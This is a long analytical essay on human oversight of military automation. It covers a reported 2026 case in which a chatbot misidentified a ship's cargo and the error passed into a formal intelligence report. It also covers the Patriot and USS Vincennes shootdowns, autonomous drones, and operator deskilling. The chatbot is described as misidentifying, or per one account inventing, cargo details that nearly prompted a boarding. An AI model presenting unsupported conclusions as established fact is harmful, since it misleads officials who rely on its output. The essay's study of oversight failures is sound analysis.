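1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and misidentified the cargo.
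3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then went out to military officials.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely. They discovered the use of the chatbot and its mistake, and the military called off the boarding.

Nobody has published the report itself, so the table is partly inference.

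| Who | What they probably had | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The intelligence on the manifest and the chatbot's answer | Comparing the two, or asking a specialist about the goods listed |
| Officials who received the report | A finished report in the usual format | A note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, or a link to the manifest |
| Planners and the boarding party | The report, and colleagues who were already acting on it | Asking the analyst how anyone knew what the cargo was |
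| Officials who made the late check | The report and the intelligence behind it | The comparison that nobody seems to have made earlier |

The chatbot made the factual mistake, but rewriting its answer as a standard report may have done more to help the mistake persist. If the analyst had forwarded the answer unchanged, every reader would have known where the claim came from. The report apparently removed the claim's provenance, the record of its source and how anyone arrived at it. CNN, as relayed by the news site Report (2026), described this format as "the kind that is trusted by military officials".

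It is reasonable to trust the format, because it normally indicates that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of standard reports have been correct, and officers trust them to that degree. Analysts then begin to base one report in ten on an unchecked chatbot conclusion, and such conclusions are right 70 per cent of the time. Overall, 92.5 per cent of reports are still correct, so the officers would hardly notice the change. But the reports based on the chatbot look the same as the others and are six times as likely to be wrong. The officers' trust would still be about right on average, but it would have lost what Lee and See call resolution, because it would no longer distinguish more reliable reports from less reliable ones.

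How easily someone could have caught the chatbot's mistake depends on what kind of mistake it was. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says that the chatbot invented details of the cargo, while other accounts say only that it misidentified the cargo. Anyone who opened the manifest could have seen that an invented item was not on it. But if the chatbot mistook a real industrial part for a nuclear component, the manifest would have seemed to confirm the report, and only someone who knew what the part was for could have caught the error.

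### How officials caught it, and what remains unknown

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's account does not explain how the error came to light. If officials always check the basis of a report before they board a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, although alarmingly late. But if one officer happened to ask a good question, the next mistaken report might get through.

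The circumstances also made a check more likely. The planners had one ship to think about, a mistake could have meant fighting China, and they could still call off the boarding at the last moment. The planners at Centcom had more than a thousand targets to hit in a day, and so had much less reason to stop and check any one of them.

The main facts rest on four anonymous sources. Dozens of outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on CNN and add little evidence. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew of the mistake or what checks the report went through before it circulated. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement, and a boarding might have led to no worse than a diplomatic protest. Another source said that this type of AI error was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, but gave no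 number.

The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

### GenAI.mil

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial AI models since December 2025. There is some reason to doubt this, because the platform's Gemini model was handling sensitive but unclassified data in February, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, whereas the chatbot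 in the ship incident drew on secret intercepts. The analyst could have pasted secret material into an unclassified tool, but that would have been a security breach, and no one has reported one.

The practice could easily spread, whichever tool it was. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 Pentagon personnel used generative AI in the spring of 2025 and 1.5 million a year later. In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official.

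The two figures cannot both be right, since a platform's weekly users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used it. The lower one may have been out of date. In early July, Edwards (2026) had already given a figure of 1.7 million in *Cameron Stanley*, a report on remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief.

Most of this use is probably harmless. Staff have praised the platform for writing memos, making slides and drafting recommendations for awards. But some of it already puts machine text into documents that outsiders rely on. In June, officials were proud of producing reports to Congress this way, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The official Harper quotes also said the department would bring the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. Analysts could then easily do what the analyst in the ship incident did, but within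 the rules and with better tools.

### Rules for marking and checking the output

Experts quoted by CNN say that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, and that no single standard governs how to verify the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. However, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the American intelligence agencies, required analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, and to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements.

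If that directive covered the ship report, its author should have made clear that the cargo's identity was an inference. How the author should have described the chatbot is less clear, because it could count as a source, a method or a writing aid. An analyst who thinks of it as a writing aid may see no more reason to mention it than to mention a spellchecker. In the ship incident, that would be reasonable for the second use of AI, which formatted the findings, but not for the first, which produced them.

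As a technical safeguard, GenAI.mil's Gemini model uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them. This should reduce made-up claims, although BGR reports that some service members worry about the default use of stored Google search results, which could bring bad information into the answers. The method can also preserve a record of sources if the answer lists the documents behind it. That list helps later readers only if the analyst copies it into the report and those readers are cleared to open the documents.

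### Options that never reach the commander

In January 2026, before the war with Iran, an American officer named Talbert described another way software can mislead a reviewer. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and whose screen is full of buildings and heat signatures. The software highlights one building, and the commander then only approves that target instead of choosing one.

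A commander can be misled even when the software works perfectly. Suppose an enemy headquarters is in one of several buildings. The software correctly gives the first a 45 per cent chance, the second 40 per cent and the third 10 per cent, with 5 per cent for the rest. If the screen shows only the most likely building, a commander who approves the strike is more likely to destroy the wrong building than the right one. A commander who saw all the figures might keep watching or call off the strike.

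Talbert argues that the triage trap is not automation bias, which he describes as giving the wrong weight to options that a person can see. In the triage trap, the alternatives "never appear at all". His description of automation bias is too narrow because it leaves out errors of omission, such as when a commander never thinks of a second building because the screen shows only one.

In Skitka's flight simulator, the gauges were always on the screen, so an attentive student could have caught every event that the aid missed. But a commander who cannot call up the other buildings will miss them however attentive he is. A useful test is whether a suspicious commander with plenty of time would have found the second building. If so, the real commander relied on the software too much. If not, more scepticism would have been of little use, and the remedy is to change what the software must display.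 Talbert proposes that military doctrine should require software to show competing hypotheses and other possible targets, even when this takes longer.

Many cases probably fall in between, where the alternatives are a few clicks away but nobody looks for them. Talbert's own examples are not clear cases of a missing option. He concedes that the American Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. He also cites the reporting on Lavender, which he calls politically contested, but reviewers there had so little time that they may not have been able to use the options they had.

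His best example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to track a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. It ranked that camera's feed below feeds with more confident matches. Another sensor later suggested that the man had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the error because the footage still existed and a separate source had given a reason to check it.

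Staff officers have always discarded most options before briefing a commander, and Talbert accepts that this problem is older than AI. A commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why. Software could also provide this information, perhaps more completely than a tired officer, if its designers made it keep the rejected options and their scores.

Combining several judgements into one number can also hide alternatives. An essay summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* recalls that President Obama's advisers disagreed in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. Two advisers who say 60 and 67 per cent have the same average as two who say 30 and 97, but the second pair must be reading the evidence very differently. A president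 who saw only the average would not know to ask them why they disagreed.

### Bad intelligence before chatbots

People have always been able to write false reports without machines. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States told the world that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely on the word of one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made them up. Albergotti's sources blamed people for the Minab strike too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers", who did not brief their colleagues on uncertainty or ask where their data came from. She added that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

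AI also makes it easy to produce work that looks careful. An analyst who wrote a standard report by hand had to spend time with the material, and might have noticed that the manifest did not support the conclusion. The finished format was therefore weak evidence that someone had thought about the content. When software can produce the same format in seconds, the format is hardly evidence at all, but readers who learned to trust it may take years to adjust.

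Speed adds to the problem. Some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, say the technology puts pressure on analysts to produce and pass on intelligence faster, according to the CNN reporting relayed in 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026). Agreement between agencies may also be weaker evidence than it used to be. The essay summarised by Head Topics warns that American agencies are likely to rely on the same underlying models. If two agencies put the same manifest into the same model, they may make the same mistake, and someone who reads both reports could take the agreement as confirmation.

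AI can still help analysts. Fortune (2024) describes a project on Chinese fentanyl trafficking that used generative AI and unclassified data. Its results far exceeded those of human analysts alone. A model could also compare a draft report with its sources and mark each unsupported claim. In the ship incident, this check might have caught an invented item, but perhaps not a misread one, because a second model could misunderstand the same industrial part.

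## Supervising a weapon that can fire by itself

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to ask where the intelligence came from. An operator supervising an air-defence missile system in automatic mode may have less than a minute to intervene before the system fires.

### A veto and the clock

When a person can only veto an attack, rather than having to approve it, the default changes from holding fire to attacking. If that person is distracted or undecided, the attack goes ahead, though a requirement for approval would have prevented it.

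To use a veto, the operator has to notice that the system is about to attack, understand what it is attacking, decide whether that is right, and act. The veto works only if

*notice* + *understand* + *decide* + *act* < *time left to stop the attack*

The operator has until impact to stop the weapon if it can be aborted in flight, as a Patriot crew can do, and otherwise only until launch. Suppose the four steps take 5, 20, 5 and 2 seconds, or 32 in total. An operator with a minute has 28 seconds to spare, enough to ask headquarters a quick question, but one with ten seconds cannot finish the second step. Two doubtful tracks at once would take 64 seconds, which is too long even with a minute.

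Understanding the situation takes longest, and longer still for someone who has not been following events. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes the general in charge of the US Army's air-defence school, who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

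Armed forces have a good reason to accept this default in some situations. Suppose a system selects 100 tracks to engage, of which 80 are enemy missiles and 20 are friendly aircraft, and its operator always judges correctly but is too late half the time. If the system needs approval to fire, 40 missiles go unopposed. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires at ten friendly aircraft. Many commanders would choose the veto. But if only ten of the tracks are missiles and 90 are friendly aircraft, requiring approval leaves five missiles unopposed, while the veto leads to attacks on 45 friendly aircraft. The right arrangement therefore depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft, which the US Army misjudged in 2003.

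### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army fielded the Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. But during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle each engagement themselves, so the crews switched the mode on. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

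In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The crew of the battery had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures behind that symbol:

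- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it.
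- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but the difference matters because a crew might be able to make a careful check in a minute but hardly in ten seconds.

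In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew may have been in the loop and approved a wrong recommendation, rather than failed to veto an automatic launch. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, and CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley considers the distinction between approving and failing to veto less important than it looks, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

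After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

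In its summary, US Central Command instead said that the battery had mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might have prevented that mistake, but would not necessarily have removed a false track caused by interference.

Hawley's version also shows how a safeguard can fail when people misunderstand what a system does by default. The officer seems to have thought that a ready launcher would not fire without a further decision. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

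### What the crews did not know

The Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

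The board identified three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

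Hawley traces the over-trust to the organisation. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but training and tactics never reflected this. The Army instead encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". Developers assumed that operators would make up for the system's known errors, and nobody tested whether they could. The Army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

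An operator who believes that the system never confuses aircraft with missiles has no reason to check its judgement, even when there is a full minute to do so.

Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had an interest in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion as he did about automation and training, in an investigation it finished in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed the Army.

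The Army then taught crews that the system could be wrong and showed them how to question its classifications. It also increased oversight of firing decisions. But in a later test of new software, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents continued when tests departed from the script. He had come to doubt that training could fully solve the problem, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

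### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded accurate data throughout. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared these recordings with what the crew said they had seen.

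| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a code type that civilian aircraft use, and military aircraft can too | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. His interrogation device did not follow the airliner automatically, and he left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

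The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting over the internal voice circuit, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his display should have shown it climbing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed on the report without looking and later said he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

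The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also tracked the aircraft. Members of its crew saw the aircraft climbing and took it for an airliner, and the captain judged that it was no threat. The *Sides* had an easier decision, because it was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, but its crew showed that people could read the situation correctly at the time.

The missile hit the airliner seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected the plane. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide about the plane. In that time he could glance at one number but not fully reassess the threat.

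A person had to authorise the shot, so formally the default was to hold fire. In practice, the crew had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it left the coast. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers on the ground that he could suspect the aircraft until someone proved it harmless, and "the proof never came". Under that reasoning, a person who must authorise a shot is in much the same position as one who can only veto it, because the ship fires if nobody clears up the doubt in time.

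### Too little trust, or too little looking?

The Aegis data aboard the *Vincennes* fitted a climbing airliner, but a fighter could have sent the same civilian code. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". The official investigation therefore supports a narrower claim than those made by CSET, which says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, and by Kahn and colleagues, who treat the case as one of algorithm aversion.

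There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the machine. They believed one another without checking the machine. The false F-14 report even began when someone trusted a machine's reading without realising where the device was pointing. The *Vincennes* is therefore good evidence of too little reliance on accurate data, but weaker evidence of aversion to it.

It is also uncertain how much difference the data would have made. The investigating officer concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one detail would have decided the matter, given everything else that pointed to an attack.

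Still, the two disasters call for opposite remedies. Patriot crews needed to doubt the symbol on the screen, whereas the *Vincennes* crew needed to trust the number on the screen more than the voice on the circuit. A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado but not the airliner.

### Similar machines, different doctrine

CSET compares the Patriot and Aegis to find out how much an organisation can shape its operators' trust. Operators can run the two systems in nearly the same ways. With either one, they can identify each track themselves, let the system identify tracks and recommend targets, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it.

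The Army and the Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and training emphasised rote drills. The Navy had several sailors identify each track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A Navy manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. CSET concludes that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human.

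The comparison shows convincingly that people using similar hardware can develop different habits, but it cannot show which approach is safer because it rests on a few incidents, 15 years apart and involving different threats. The Navy manual also dates from 1991, so it is only indirect evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned three years earlier. Under the manual's rules, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. A Patriot crew could have followed that rule and still shot down the Tornado.

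Two people in a van could no longer keep track of a crowded sky, so after 2003 the Army moved towards the Navy's approach and tested a coordination centre that Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. A larger team has more chances to catch an error. On the *Vincennes*, though, one officer stood up and said the aircraft was a "possible" commercial flight, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, and the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14. Extra people help only if some of them check the original data and the commander has time to act on what they find.

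### Drones that finish the attack alone

A Patriot operator at least has a veto. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, often in the last part of the flight. A drone with automatic final guidance can continue without the link, and the operator then cannot stop it, however alert they are.

Designs differ in what the operator decides beforehand. In the simpler kind, the operator marks an object seen through the drone's camera, and the software keeps it in view and steers the drone towards it. This is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here, because a person has selected the target. The software may still lose the object behind smoke or switch to a similar one nearby. In the other kind, the operator chooses an area and a type of target, and the software selects the object to attack. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia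 reportedly worked this way.

The two designs leave different gaps between judgement and impact. An operator who marks a truck ten seconds before the link fails knows roughly what the drone will hit, though someone may walk up to the truck in the meantime. If the operator instead sends a drone to search an area half an hour away, they have to make the judgement before anyone has seen the scene.

How well such software recognises targets depends heavily on the surroundings. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. On a ruined street, a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot, and software that matches patterns in pixels cannot distinguish the two. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, also describes authorising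 fire at the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2009, after radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners had all pointed to the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded. Human judgement can also fail, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped.

But his contrast between sky and street is too simple, because the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the airliner were all in the air. They were hard to identify because of the traffic around them, the faulty signals and the shortage of time. An autonomous weapon may be safe to use in an empty sky, but that sky can become crowded within an hour.

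A drone's hit rate can rise because the drone no longer crashes when jamming cuts the link, even if its software is no better at telling a military truck from a civilian one. To measure recognition, testers would therefore also have to show the software many objects it should not attack and count how often it attacked them.

### Choosing the area, the time and the target

When nobody can intervene during the attack, people have to use their judgement beforehand, when they choose where the weapon may search, for how long, and for what. Suppose a drone's software wrongly matches 1 per cent of civilian trucks to its target profile, and the drone attacks the first match it finds. The operator thinks there are military trucks in the area, but there are none.

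| Area | Search time | Civilian trucks seen | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert track | 30 minutes | 1 | 1% |
| Main road | 15 minutes | 50 | 39% |
| Main road | 30 minutes | 100 | 63% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows, and the operator's choices account for the whole difference. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the software confuses one common model of truck with a military vehicle, the danger could be much higher on a road where many people drive that model.

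The software here makes no recommendations for the operator to accept, so over-trust takes a different form. The operator may assume that an accuracy figure from a test range will hold in a town, or that a road that was empty in the morning will still be empty in the afternoon. Operators can make either mistake even when they are calm and have hours to think, so more time alone will not prevent it. They also need to know where the software has failed in tests and what is likely to pass through the area.

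People far from the battlefield make some of these choices. Whoever programmed the Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles helped to decide the Tornado's fate before the crew saw a symbol. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that weaknesses such as brittleness (the tendency to fail in unusual situations) are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" by the time a system reaches the troops. This goes a little too far, since operators can still choose to use a system in a desert rather than on a main road. But to make that choice well, they need to know what the designers know about the software's errors.

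Learning from mistakes is harder too. After the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns, investigators could use recordings and witnesses to work out what had happened. If jamming cuts a drone's video along with its controls, the operator may lose sight of the target area before the software chooses a target. Unless another drone films the result, the operator may not be able to tell whether the strike hit the right truck.

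## Loss of skill, staff and alternatives

Dependence on targeting software is harder to undo than over-reliance, which an officer can correct at once by starting to check the software properly. An organisation depends on software when it can no longer do the task, or judge the software's work, without it. Its staff may have lost the skill, it may have let skilled staff go, or it may have no other system ready.

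### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to explain how operators lose skill. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. An operator who used to run the process by hand now mostly watches it. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people seldom need it. People also build up that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The operator, now less skilled, still has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

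Suppose an analyst used to judge 100 vehicles a week, ten of them difficult. If software handles the 90 easy ones, the analyst gets a tenth of the practice and no longer sees the ordinary trucks that make an odd one stand out.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Checking is easier in targeting, where a reviewer may have evidence that the software lacks, such as an informant's report. But the reviewer still needs enough skill to know which evidence would show whether the software is right.

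Bainbridge also worried that the automated systems of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Some operators resisted automation. She knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control when no managers were present.

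### What happened to doctors and pilots

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on only on certain days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

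The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided procedures before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The software may not have been the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after it arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. They had almost 28 years' experience on average and still did nearly half of those procedures unaided, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. If the software was responsible, they had more likely become used to searching less carefully.

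A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After |
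|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results changed significantly. The margins of error allow for a small decline, but not one as large as the central Polish estimate. Both results could still be right. The Norwegian measure ignored the smallest growths, and the Polish decline may have been mostly in small adenomas, since the doctors there found about as many advanced ones as before. The software also did not help the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it.

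Bainbridge's worry about later generations has had one small test, with an encouraging result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with such software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided procedures each, the doctors trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and those trained without it in 30.3 per cent. With three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the gap. Still, the software could help trainees learn by pointing out growths they have missed.

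Pilots seem to keep some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots to compare with, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

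### Whether targeting analysts would lose skill too

The pilots' difficulties are more relevant, because reviewing targets is almost entirely mental work. The task in the colonoscopy studies resembles searching drone video for vehicles, but not judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. Analysts could fare worse than the doctors, because an analyst whose software is on every day gets no unaided practice. An analyst may also never learn who died in a strike, whereas a laboratory can confirm what a doctor removed.

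Military evidence is much thinner. The nearest case is the Patriot officers who had lost some of their skill at following air traffic by 2003, but neglect in training may explain that loss as well as automation does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who hand more of their thinking to AI tools score lower on critical thinking, though this could also be because weaker thinkers hand over more. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after test of targeting analysts working without their software.

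Some Pentagon offices are nevertheless taking away opportunities for staff to practise without AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to look at a team member's work unless it has been through AI at least once. The official wants to force staff to learn "a different skill". They may well learn it, but a team that follows this rule will also stop producing work that shows how good its members are without AI.

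### Where the saved time goes

Software could give reviewers more time by taking over tedious work. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 people each worked 40 hours a week, they spent 4,000 hours, or four hours per strike, while the one person spends about 14 seconds on each. Using a tenth of the saved hours for review would add 24 minutes per target.

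Sankar has an interest in impressive figures, and he was describing planning, not checks on whether a target is lawful. He denied that AI picks the targets. But his account of the Iran war suggests that much of the saving went into more strikes and more attempts at each plan. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, he said that US forces carried out more than twice as many strikes per day as in earlier conflicts of that scale, and that planners could make 30 attempts at a plan instead of one. The extra attempts could improve a plan in many ways, but if all 30 start from the same outdated database entry, the missile will still hit the school.

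Commanders have understandable reasons to spend the time on more strikes. They can count the targets they hit, but the wrongful strikes that careful reviewers prevent do not appear in the statistics. They also have reason to hurry when the enemy can move or shoot back.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see capable software may underestimate how many people and how much time a judgement still needs. Suppose analysts spend nine hours collecting information on a target and one hour judging it. Software cuts the collecting to six minutes, so the whole job takes 66 minutes. If an impressed commander then asks for the job in half the time, the analysts have to cut the hour of judgement, because skipping the collecting entirely would save only six minutes.

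Speeding up one task can also create a need to speed up another. The same paper notes that artillery units with faster targeting will quickly run out of ammunition unless the Army also speeds up resupply, and it proposes software to do so. It also proposes software for planning air strikes, which now takes 72 hours. The expected benefits include fewer staff, a shorter cycle and the freedom to add targets later than planners can today. Each benefit is useful in a war, but adding a target later leaves less time to find mistakes.

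There is better evidence that targeting software has produced more targets than that it has reduced staff. Israeli analysts produced far more targets with the Gospel than before. The American team of twenty matched a cell of 2,000 in an exercise, which does not show that the Army cut staff. The Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-harm teams were a political decision that software did not require. If an army did shrink its cells to match the software, it could not easily reverse the decision. Twenty people working by the old methods would do about 1 per cent of the old cell's work, and training replacements takes time that a war may not allow.

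### Replacing Claude inside Maven

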